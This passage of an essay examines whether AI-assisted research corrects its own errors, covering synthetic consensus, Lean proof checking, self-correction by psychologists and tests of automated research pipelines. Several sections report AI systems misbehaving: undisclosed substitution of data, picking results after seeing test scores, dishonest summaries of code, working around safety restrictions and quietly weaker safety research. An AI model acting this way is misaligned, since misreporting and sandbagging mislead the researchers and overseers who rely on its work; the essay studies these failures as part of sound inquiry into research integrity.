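The comparison with human science also overstates how independent human errors are. Jeannot describes them as largely uncorrelated, but physicists who believed in the aether made the same mistake, and psychologists' shared methods led to the replication crisis. Earlier in the same essay, Jeannot says AI is free of the confirmation biases that lead whole communities to miss promising directions. If people and AI systems do have different blind spots, a mix of human and AI checkers should catch more errors than either group would alone. Research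 teams can also choose not to use the same model at every stage.

### Agreement by repetition

A claim can also escape correction because it looks settled. Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, calls this "synthetic consensus" in *When Errors Become Consensus* (August 2026). The claim seems credible mainly because people and machines keep repeating it, and much less because anyone has tested it independently. Synthetic consensus has three conditions. People cite or summarise the claim without rechecking the evidence. The claim appears in many kinds of sources, from review articles and textbooks to databases and AI systems. Every reuse makes it look more legitimate, however weak the original evidence was.

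Hu's main example is the nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig, who taught that protein was the only true nutrient and powered the muscles. In 1865 he launched a meat extract as a restorative, and doctors, scientists and Florence Nightingale endorsed it. That same year Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus climbed the Faulhorn, in the Swiss Alps, on a diet without protein. They measured the energy they used and the nitrogen they excreted, which indicates how much protein a body has broken down, and found that fats and carbohydrates had fuelled the climb. Liebig, who had never tested his theory rigorously, defended it aggressively. The extract turned out to contain almost no protein, but it kept selling, and the theory shaped diets and research for decades.

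The refutation came almost at once, so the failure was in the last of the four steps, in which people accept the correction and act on it. A reader of Hu's article suggested that the claim lasted because it made money. Hu replied that correction is a public good, since everyone benefits from an accurate record but almost nobody is rewarded for producing one.

In this argument, AI speeds up an existing problem. Researchers already go on citing retracted papers, and paper mills add doubtful ones faster than editors can remove them. Language models can then restate the claims with almost no effort, and Hu expects the original doubts to fade with each restatement. The best evidence Hu cites is a finding by Shumailov and colleagues that models trained indiscriminately on other models' output permanently lose the rarer parts of the original data. That finding is about models getting worse, and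 Hu gives no example of anyone following a false claim through a series of AI summaries and measuring whether readers came to believe it more.

Hu also argues that slow publishing used to limit the spread of errors, but this is hard to reconcile with the case of Liebig, whose theory survived long after it was refuted, before there were computers. His case fits better with the view in Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* that language models are mostly making old problems worse. That is only mildly comforting, because correction was already slow when there was less to correct.

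AI can spread corrections quickly as well as errors. A printed textbook keeps a mistake until the next edition, whereas an AI system that checked a database of retractions before answering could drop a claim the same day. Hu is involved in two industry efforts to improve how research organisations handle unreliable papers, one of which aims to get AI developers to build corrections and retractions into their systems. Most AI models still have no such arrangement, and a retraction often appears only on the original PDF while the claim continues to circulate elsewhere.

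### A scientific monoculture

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools could make science more efficient but more vulnerable to error, just as planting a single crop is efficient but lets one pest destroy the whole field. Scientists might come to favour the questions that the tools handle well, which Messeri and Crockett call a monoculture of knowing. They might also let the standpoint built into the tools replace the varied standpoints of human researchers, which would be a monoculture of knowers.

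Research can narrow to a few methods, forming a "monoculture of knowing", without anyone choosing it. When online studies became popular, social scientists began to use more questionnaires and fewer measures of behavior, because questionnaires are easier to run online. Such narrowing threatens self-correction because some errors show up only under a different method. If scientists mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all possible hypotheses, they won't notice that other methods have fallen out of use.

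Messeri and Crockett point out that human science has been a monoculture before. Scientists from similar backgrounds mistook their shared outlook for objectivity, and its narrowness became visible only after people from other backgrounds joined. This supports the reply that AI's faults are mostly human faults, but it also shows that the remedy was to bring in different people. A field that replaces its newcomers with copies of a model would lose that remedy.

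Their warning was a prediction in 2024, and data now support part of it. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, James Evans and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that AI adoption shrank the range of topics under study by 4.63% and reduced engagement between scientists by 22%. The narrowing of topics is small, and neither figure is a measure of errors, but the drop in engagement is more worrying for self-correction. Evans and colleagues also found more overlapping research, which could expose mistakes if groups compared their results, but groups that engage less with each other are less likely to do so.

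Uniformity may depend on how developers design the tools. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated teams of researchers working on a shared problem. Each team's strategy was a string of yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision could depend on several others, much as the right statistical model depends on how the data were collected. A team could change a decision within its own speciality, copy a more successful neighbour, or ask an AI about the decisions that computers handle well.

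When the AI gave every team the same advice, it helped only if those decisions were fairly separate from the rest of the problem and the teams used the AI in moderation. Otherwise the teams converged too early and did worse in the long run. Having the AI choose at random among several top solutions also helped only when those decisions were fairly separate. Advice tailored to each team's situation helped much more widely, though Fazelpour and colleagues caution that real scientists would first have to write down much of what they now know only tacitly.

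In this simulation, a team always knows how well its strategy is working and can tell whether an alternative is better. A monoculture there can at worst leave everyone with a second-rate answer. Bowkis and colleagues worry about research in which nobody can tell how good the answer is.

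## The case that it depends on how results can be checked

A third view is that whether AI-assisted research corrects its errors depends on how quickly and reliably people can check the results, so a single verdict for all research would be misleading. Some researchers learn within seconds whether an answer is right, while others wait decades or never find out. People also have very different chances of catching a mistake in a proof, in a drug trial and in an argument about the future. Both sides already partly accept this view. Chen and colleagues chose problems on which a benchmark could show whether a fix worked, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* mainly warns about work that people can't judge reliably.

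### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In a November 2024 post on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Success is easy to establish on a crisp task, such as alphabetizing a list of names, and hard to establish on a fuzzy one, such as deciding which of ten experiments is most worth running. Most tasks fall somewhere in between. For example, anyone can mark the factual errors in a summary, but readers will disagree about which of two accurate summaries is better.

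According to *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether a clear goal has been met. "Make this course more interesting" has an unclear goal, while nobody can confirm success at "Design a bridge that will stand for a century" for a hundred years. Benchmarks rarely include fuzzy tasks because they are hard to grade. An AI system's scores therefore come mostly from tasks with clear goals and easily checked results, and may be weak evidence of how well it does the rest of its research.

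Researchers can sometimes make a fuzzy task crisper. *Alignment is not solved* gives the example of automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another and a third grades the result. For areas with no such score, Leike suggests that people write a rubric, let the AI optimise its work against it, and refine the rubric until it is hard to cheat. But a score helps only if it measures what people care about, and Leike calls automated auditing "very imperfect" even though it was Anthropic's best measure of alignment.

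AI systems may also do their worst work on the tasks that are hardest to check, where people are least able to notice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports one user's impression that the AI models available at the time barely tried on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. Newer models have since replaced them, so this may no longer hold.

### Three kinds of research

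Carlsmith sorts research in a similar way, by the methods people have for evaluating it. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to improve a measured score, and Carlsmith calls it "number-go-up". Training a language model to predict internet text is an example. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and its loss depends on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next:

loss = −log₂(probability given to that word)

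A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2 bits. Researchers average the loss over many words and try to minimize that average. If two laboratories disagree about whether a change helped, they can both compute the average on the same text.

Carlsmith's "normal science" covers ordinary empirical science and mathematics. Researchers can't use a single number to decide whether an experiment was well designed or what its result means, but they can usually test an interpretation's predictions with other experiments. Baker and colleagues, whom Carlsmith cites, trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that this hid the model's cheating without removing it. A team that doubted this finding could train another model the same way and compare its written reasoning with its actions.

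People doing conceptual research can't rely on experiments or proofs when they need an answer, so they think, argue and come to a view. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, futurism and Nick Bostrom's early (2014) case for worrying about AI alignment.

These categories describe how people evaluate a piece of work, not how hard someone had to think to produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions, so it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. Work can also become easier to evaluate. For example, people can now run experiments on whether an AI might behave well in training for deceptive reasons, which they could once only argue about.

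Carlsmith isn't sure that conceptual research will be harder to automate, and already finds AI models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. But a system can be good at producing arguments even if no one can correct its mistakes. Philosophers agree more about which arguments are good than about which conclusions are true, so reviewers could keep approving skilful arguments for a false conclusion.

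Many projects mix all three kinds of research. A company might raise a safety score, run experiments to find out why it rose, and then argue that the system is safe to deploy. People can check the whole argument only as well as they can check its fuzziest step.

### Letting a computer check the proof

Mathematicians can get the strongest checks by writing their proofs for a computer to check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof-checking software among mathematicians, and its users share a library, Mathlib, of nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can cite.

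Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means twice some whole number. If the two numbers are 2a and 2b, a proof has to supply a whole number c such that 2a + 2b = 2c. The author supplies c = a + b and cites a library theorem which implies that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that the theorem applies to these numbers and that the result matches the claim. If the author had supplied c = ab instead, the theorem wouldn't imply that 2a + 2b = 2ab, and the kernel would reject the proof. A long proof contains a huge number of steps like this, and the kernel checks every one.

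A mathematician using Lean can ignore who or what wrote a proof, and how clever or honest the author was, provided the kernel that checks it has no faults. In lecture notes from MIT, everything outside the kernel counts as "untrusted search", including any code that a language model writes. Carlsmith's detective, by contrast, had to consider whether the suspect was clever enough to invent a good alibi.

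Kernels sometimes have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug to avoid proving a theorem, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Lean's developers recommend running proofs through several separately written checkers, which are less likely to share a bug. Breitner built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

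Until recently, most mathematics took too much work to prove formally. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had turned a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The example states that for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

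Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but no proof of it would pass. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, because the proof would pass and readers would think somebody had proved the harder theorem.

Such slips can easily occur in long statements. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern.

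Readers may also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290 cases the blogger counted, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. A sign error, the kind of mistake a kernel would have caught, has since led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

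### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If true, this would tightly limit how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim proofs every year and almost all are wrong. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper explaining the argument.

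The next day the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for this:

1. The formal statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in print sixteen months before the proof appeared.
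2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the version in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted it. They worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports further checks run on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems and found no errors. Rubinstein published the scripts so anyone could repeat the checks.

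Nobody had to read 17 million lines or trust Claude, but the speed also owed a lot to earlier human work. If stating the hypothesis had taken 10,000 new lines, as it did for the Hodge conjecture, experts would have had to read those lines before certifying anything.

The checks also don't explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. The second draft, from 22 November, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. For a while at least, mathematicians could be sure the theorem was true without being able to follow its proof.

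### Fields that have to wait

Few fields have anything like Lean's kernel. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, finds that automation has advanced less in laboratory biology, medicine and the social sciences, where experiments take time, depend on physical materials or people, and raise ethical questions. It also describes current systems as much weaker at validating results and rejecting bad ones than at searching, drafting and coding.

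Suppose an AI system predicts that a new pill will cut the yearly risk of a stroke from 2% to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of confirming this with the usual statistical test, doctors would need to follow about 10,800 patients in each of two groups for a year, or about 2,200 in each for five years. A faster computer can't replace the patients or the years of follow-up.

Medicine has a clearer goal than philosophy, and trials can test its predictions. But trials are slow and expensive, so people look for earlier signs that a study is sound. AI tools can now collect many of those signs cheaply.

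### Checking integrity and judging quality

In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) warns against reading too much into such signs. She separates integrity filtering, which checks that a paper is what it claims to be, from epistemic filtering, which tries to judge how good the science is. Integrity filtering might involve checking whether the references exist, the text is plagiarised, or the code gives the reported numbers. Hullman thinks current AI is well suited to these checks. A paper that fails them has a real problem, but a worthless paper may still pass.

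Hullman examined 23 recent papers that link machine-detectable signs to research quality and found that many blur this distinction. Some propose making acceptance depend on preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data. Others treat replicability as a mark of good research.

Replication is an imperfect test of whether a finding is true. A real effect may fail to replicate because the study is too small or too noisy, and a false one may replicate repeatedly. In machine learning, for example, a model can outscore others every time because its training data included the test questions.

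In the psychology figures behind Ioannidis's table, 35 of 80 positive findings were true, and a study had a 35% chance of detecting a true effect. If researchers repeated each study once, about 12 of the true findings would replicate, along with about 2 of the 45 false ones, so the share of true findings would rise from 44% to about 84%. A successful replication can therefore be good evidence, at least when the two studies don't share a fault. But a journal that accepted only replicated findings would turn away about 23 of the 35 true ones.

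Preregistration helps readers tell a prediction from an explanation devised afterwards. AI could help enforce it. In a study of 201 PLOS articles that Hullman cites, only 14% had a reviewer who mentioned looking at the preregistration. But an unplanned analysis can still be valid if the statistics account for the choices researchers made after seeing the data, and methods exist for doing this. Requiring preregistration would also penalise exploratory work, including much of machine learning.

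Filters also change what researchers produce. If a filter rewards preregistration and replicability, researchers will put more effort into those and less into things it can't measure, such as better theory. A filter may also reject promising ideas that look bad at first. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the Earth-centred one but initially less accurate. Hullman suggests that a demand for consistent results might have discouraged early work on language models, because their gains varied widely from test to test.

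The case for using such filters anyway is that human reviewers can't keep up. As AI increases the number of submissions, overloaded reviewers make more erratic decisions, which encourages authors to submit more weak papers in the hope that some get accepted. An AI reviewer can check every paper in detail, and even a rough filter might do better than a person with only twenty minutes for each paper.

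Hullman accepts that the overload is real and doesn't want to ban AI from reviewing. She thinks a tool's developers should state what each sign is meant to reveal, which decision it should inform, when it will mislead, and how authors are likely to adapt to it. Leaving the final decision to people isn't enough, because busy reviewers tend to rely on whatever a tool flags.

She tested this with a statistical model of psychology studies. Knowing whether an exact replication had succeeded, or whether the original result was statistically significant, helped identify studies with a strong signal relative to the noise, but didn't help decide whether the reported effect pointed in the right direction. This can happen when evidence carries some information but too little to change a decision. Suppose 95% of effects point the right way, and 80% still do among those that fail to replicate. A reviewer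 who accepts any result that is more likely right than wrong will accept them all, with or without knowing the replication results.

Clearer assumptions would improve the filters but wouldn't reduce the backlog of papers awaiting review. Hullman doesn't compare a rough filter with an exhausted reviewer, and the filter may well judge a single paper better. But exhausted reviewers don't all make the same mistakes, so a good paper that one journal rejects has a chance at the next. If every journal adopts the same filter, they will all reject the good papers it misjudges. Integrity checks carry less of this risk, but they probably won't keep the number of submissions down for long, since an AI system can supply real references and working code for a pointless study.

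## Whether authors, human or machine, report their own errors

Before any reviewer or filter sees a paper, its authors are most likely to know what is wrong with it. They know how many analyses they tried, which participants they excluded and which measures they left out. They can sometimes report an error just by writing to the journal, while an outsider who suspects one has to reconstruct the method from a short description, ask for data that the authors may not share, and perhaps repeat the whole study.

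### The Loss-of-Confidence Project

In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) invited psychologists to publicly disown their own findings. The idea came from Dana Carney, who announced in 2016 that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had reported. Contributors had to have lost confidence in a study's main result because of a fault in its design or analysis, and they had to take responsibility for the fault. Failed replications by other people were not sufficient grounds.

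The project's website had about 4,700 page views, and the first call, which lasted about seven months, brought in statements about six studies. Seven more arrived after a draft of the article appeared online. Seven of the 13 statements described p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the ones that give the desired result, often without realising that this makes the statistics misleading. In a study of pattern recognition in chess masters, Christopher Chabris tried different rules for discarding outlying trials and kept an uncommon one that supported the hypothesis. Stefan Schmukle had two versions of a psychological test and two ways of measuring finger length. Only one of the four combinations gave a significant correlation, and only that one went into the paper. Readers could hardly have discovered either fact from the published articles.

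Other errors were accidents. Julia Strand found that a timer in her experiment's software had slowed responses in one condition. The original article's title stated that a pulsing circle reduces the effort of listening to speech, but the corrected article's title states that it increases that effort.

Even these willing authors sometimes needed prompting. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine asked a journal to retract their study after a colleague preparing a workshop with their public data questioned the statistical model. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann had reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames were more likely to be managers. They gave up the claim after another researcher reanalysed an expanded version of their data.

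Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 researchers anonymously to find out how unusual such doubts are. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, but only 17% of that group (about 24 of 139) had said so publicly. Most of those did so in a later paper, in a conference talk or on social media, where readers of the original article might never see it. Someone else may have prompted some of them, so the rate of unprompted correction could be even lower.

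Among those who had kept quiet, 68% said they weren't sure enough that the finding was wrong, and 46% thought it had attracted too little attention to need a correction. A third worried about hurting their coauthors' feelings, and about a quarter about how others would see the admission. Many of these authors had stopped partway through the four steps to a full correction, after noticing a possible error but before confirming it. The sample was not representative, since Rohrer and colleagues recruited through social media and mailing lists, some devoted to research methods.

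### Why careers seldom reward a correction

Hu's description of correction as a public good fits these answers well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher spends four weeks reanalysing an old study and writing up the mistake, and that this saves 20 other groups two weeks each, or 40 weeks in total. Science as a whole benefits, but the researcher has given up four weeks, and a hiring committee would probably have preferred a new paper.

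Rohrer and colleagues describe other obstacles to reporting one's own errors. A correction to one part of a study may make people doubt the sound parts, or everything else the author has published. Most retractions result from misconduct, so an honest author who requests one risks looking like a fraud. Journals can be slow or reluctant to publish corrections, and authors have no standard procedure to follow after losing confidence in a result. Rohrer and colleagues suggest giving voluntarily withdrawn papers a separate label and letting authors update articles while the old versions remain available.

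They also think authors may overestimate the damage to their reputations, because psychologists have responded warmly to recent self-corrections. This is encouraging, though the project set out to make such admissions respectable and gave contributors a publication in return. Even so, few came forward. About 12% of the survey's respondents, some 38 people, described a loss of confidence that met the project's strict conditions. That is nearly three times the number of statements the project received from all of psychology.

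### Four failures in AI-written research

An AI system doesn't need to impress a hiring committee, so its papers might be franker about errors. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, the study behind Undark's account of the invented dataset, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a project from an idea to a finished paper. Luo and colleagues looked for four failures: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after seeing how they turned out.

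They made up a task so that it couldn't have been in the training data of the models behind the systems. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, which is accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The research system has to develop a method that learns the rule from examples.

In the benchmark test, Luo and colleagues asked each system to choose four of 20 datasets, which had meaningless names and varying difficulty. They listed the best score to date beside each name, so a high score indicated an easy dataset. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers when it saw the scores, compared with 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory did not favor easy datasets, but in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, which is a poor way to pick a benchmark,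 though arbitrary rather than self-serving.

Undark's account came from the leakage test, in which researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a perfect method could then score only about 80% or 70%, unless it used those labels. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory used them in 20 runs each. In four runs, The AI Scientist v2 got near-perfect scores by replacing the data with a smaller sample or with data of its own. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one run and synthetic data in another, and disclosed neither in the finished papers. The reason recorded in its log for using synthetic data was faster prototyping.

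The metric test used two equally good ways of scoring a method, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. Luo and colleagues corrupted the test labels so that one score would look worse, then checked which score each system reported. They found no sign that either system left out a score because it was worse. When the instructions mentioned the shape score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, even when it was the worse one. When the colour score came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported something else instead of either score in 16 of its 40 runs.

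The clearest failure was choosing a method after seeing the test results. Suppose ten methods are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test of 1,000 questions, the best of the ten will typically score about 72% by chance. A researcher who tries all ten on the test and reports only the best score will therefore typically overstate that method's accuracy by about two percentage points. To avoid this, researchers are supposed to choose a method using other data and use the test set only once, at the end.

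The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both gave their internal scoring access to test results while they were still choosing among experiments. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and swapped the test results so that the best experiment in training had the worst test score. They left the training and validation results unchanged, so a sound procedure would have kept choosing the same experiment. After the swap, the AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the best training results in 31.5% of trials, down from 82%, and the one with the worst in 49%, up from zero. Agent Laboratory changed less, choosing the experiment with the best training results in 78.5% of trials before the swap and 43.5% after.

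Both systems date from 2025 and are no longer state of the art, and all of this took place within machine learning. But the selection problem comes from how the developers built the scoring step, so a more capable model wouldn't necessarily remove it.

### What the logs reveal

Luo and colleagues next tested whether an auditor could spot these failures, using a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written instructions on what to look for. For each failure, it checked 200 projects, half of which had that failure. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs of the whole research process.

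| Failure | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the logs and code, the auditor flagged 78% of the faulty projects, up from 47% without them, and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones, down from 44%. Tossing a coin would flag 50% of each. The improvement is large, but the auditor is not yet usable as a filter. If one project in ten were faulty, then among 1,000 projects it would flag 78 of the 100 faulty ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so more than three quarters of the projects it flagged would be sound.

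Luo and colleagues also planted some of the faults, because the two systems produced few or no cases of leakage and metric misuse. For leakage, they edited the logs to match. The auditor therefore had accurate logs to work from. It would presumably do worse with a system that kept misleading logs, or with a fault that left no trace in them.

Even so, the comparison is directly relevant to process-based trust. The four failures are faults in how a system did the research, and the finished paper gave this auditor no useful evidence of them. People who trust an AI-written paper because it reads like careful work may be relying on equally poor evidence. They need a record of how the system did the research before they can trust its process.

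Such a record would have helped with the psychologists' papers too. Chabris knew about the discarded outlier rules and readers didn't, so the correction had to wait for a confession. If an AI system had done the same analysis and kept a full log, anyone who had it could have counted the rules the system tried.

### Pipelines that criticise their own work

Developers have started to build criticism into their pipelines. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which agents with different roles argue about each project twice. Before the experiments, one agent proposes bold hypotheses, another checks whether they are feasible, and a third looks for weaknesses. Afterwards, an optimist, a sceptic and a methodologist argue over the results. When an experiment fails, the system tries to diagnose why, then either repairs the experiment or looks for a new hypothesis.

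The software also checks its own numbers. During the experiments, it records every measured value in a registry that the writing agent can read but not change. A separate program compares the numbers in the draft with the registry. It rejects the draft if the abstract or results contain a number with no match, and replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere with a visible placeholder.

Liu and colleagues measured what each part of the system contributed by removing it and running the system on ten topics, keeping the best of three attempts at each. Without the debates, the average quality of the papers fell from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10. Without the repair step, the system finished papers on six topics instead of ten. Without the number check, the count of papers good enough to accept rose from three to five, so a judge who saw only the papers would have preferred this version, but three of the five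 contained values that nobody had measured.

The check doesn't detect real measurements that are meaningless. In a project comparing eight ways of validating a statistical model, all eight produced identical results with zero bias, a sign that the experiment had failed. The zeros were genuine measurements, so they passed. When a person asked the system to make sure the eight methods could produce different outcomes, the next version worked. Across ten topics, human guidance at six important points raised the average quality score from 4.03 to 7.27, while having a person approve every step raised it only to 5.19.

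### One reflection is often too few

Many pipelines attempt self-repair by showing a model the record of a failed experiment and asking for one explanation. But the same symptom can have several causes. If a score stops improving, the idea may be wrong, the test may be too insensitive, or the code may have a bug. A model that accepts the first plausible cause may spend the rest of its time adjusting the wrong thing.

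Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, built a system called SAGE on top of AutoResearchClaw to deal with this. After a failure, a model must propose three to five explanations and cite evidence for each. A separate critic scores the explanations, and a fixed rule uses the top one to determine whether the system repairs the method, repairs the experimental design or, if the flaw is fatal, generates a new hypothesis. Simple coding failures are repaired through a separate process.

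On 12 topics in five fields, SAGE obtained at least one relevant measurement on 11, and the version with ordinary reflection did so on five. Two of the ordinary version's failures came from technical faults unrelated to reflection. Without those two topics, SAGE succeeded on nine of ten and the ordinary version on five, which is still a large difference. In one forecasting project, the code at first ran no experiment. After SAGE fixed that, the error scores were implausibly large, and SAGE ran another diagnosis and traced them to a wrong denominator. The ordinary version never fixed the first problem.

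SAGE was also better at stopping when it had no usable result. On one statistics topic, neither version obtained a usable measurement. SAGE ran out of attempts and wrote no paper, while the ordinary version wrote one with unsupported claims.

But a system can repair an experiment and still report it incorrectly. One SAGE paper named a standard artificial dataset when the code had used Californian house prices. A paper by The AI Scientist v2 reported using professional particle-physics software, though the code had fitted a simple formula to labels it had generated itself. SAGE's number check covered only the tables, so a number it blanked out in one paper's table remained in the text beside it. The check also misread the commas in large numbers and blanked out 24 genuine values in one paper before Ma and colleagues fixed it. A strict AI reviewer gave the papers from both versions about 2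 or 3 out of 10.

### How often models misreport their work

The models in these pipelines also differ in how honestly they describe what they have done. Developers publish some measurements of this in system cards, which describe the testing of a new model. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But Anthropic also caught the model working around safety restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored internally.

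Claude Fable 5, released in June, had a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of code, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's system card as quoted by the company Digital Applied (2026). These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier rates of 45% for cheating and 29% for lying in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, because those came from impossible tasks, where an honest model has to admit failure every time.

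The drop from 65.2% to 4.6% suggests that models can be trained to report more honestly, at least on work that developers know how to check. At 4.6%, a project that depended on 20 such summaries would still have about a 61% chance of containing at least one dishonest one, if the summaries were independent. Models can also misreport in ways other than falsely claiming to have completed a task. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so.

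### Candour without a career

Some of the reasons researchers gave for keeping quiet don't apply to an AI system, which has no coauthors' feelings to hurt and no academic reputation to lose. A complete SAGE run costs about $10 to $20 in model fees, so checking old work may become affordable even for findings that have attracted little notice. The most common reason researchers gave, uncertainty about whether anything is wrong, seems likely to remain. SAGE's competing explanations can reduce that uncertainty, but the eight identical results show how easily a pipeline can miss a fault when every number is real.

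Having no career also removes a reason for an AI to be honest, as Thais and colleagues pointed out. Other pressures can replace those of a career, such as the training that Greenblatt complained about, or a scoring step like the one in The AI Scientist v2, which favoured high test results much as a journal might.

Authors can also take years to recognise an error. Chabris published the chess study in 1992 and disowned it more than 25 years later, after learning to analyse such data differently. An AI system's involvement, however, usually ends with the paper. AutoResearchClaw keeps lessons from its mistakes, but by default a lesson loses half its weight every 30 days, so about 0.02% remains after a year. The lessons also go to later projects, so they don't help readers of the earlier papers.

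Complete logs would make it less important for an AI author to report its own errors, because other people could look for them. But the researchers and companies that run the systems would have to release the logs, and they still have reputations to protect.

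## What reviewers miss and what AI reviewers catch

When authors don't report an error, the peer reviewers, the few experts a journal asks to read a paper before accepting it, have the next chance to notice it. Researchers measure how well reviewers catch errors with planted-error tests, in which they insert known errors into a paper and count how many a reviewer finds. The same kind of test can also be used on AI reviewers.

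Such tests can measure recall, the share of real errors that a reviewer finds, and precision, the share of reported errors that are real. If a paper has ten errors and a reviewer reports eight problems, six of which are real errors, recall is 60% and precision is 75%. Anyone can get high recall by objecting to everything, so a recall figure means little without some idea of the precision.

### Nine major errors, fewer than three found

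The best-known test of human reviewers took place at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 of the journal's reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training during the study, but it made little difference. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a faulty way of deciding which patients get which treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it.

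Finding 2.58 errors out of nine is a recall of 29%. If two such reviewers missed errors independently, they would find about half between them, and three would find about 64%. In practice they would probably do worse, because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

But the counts may understate how well reviewers do. One reviewer in a similar *BMJ* test, with eight planted errors, later wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. That review scored three out of eight, though it would have served an editor well.

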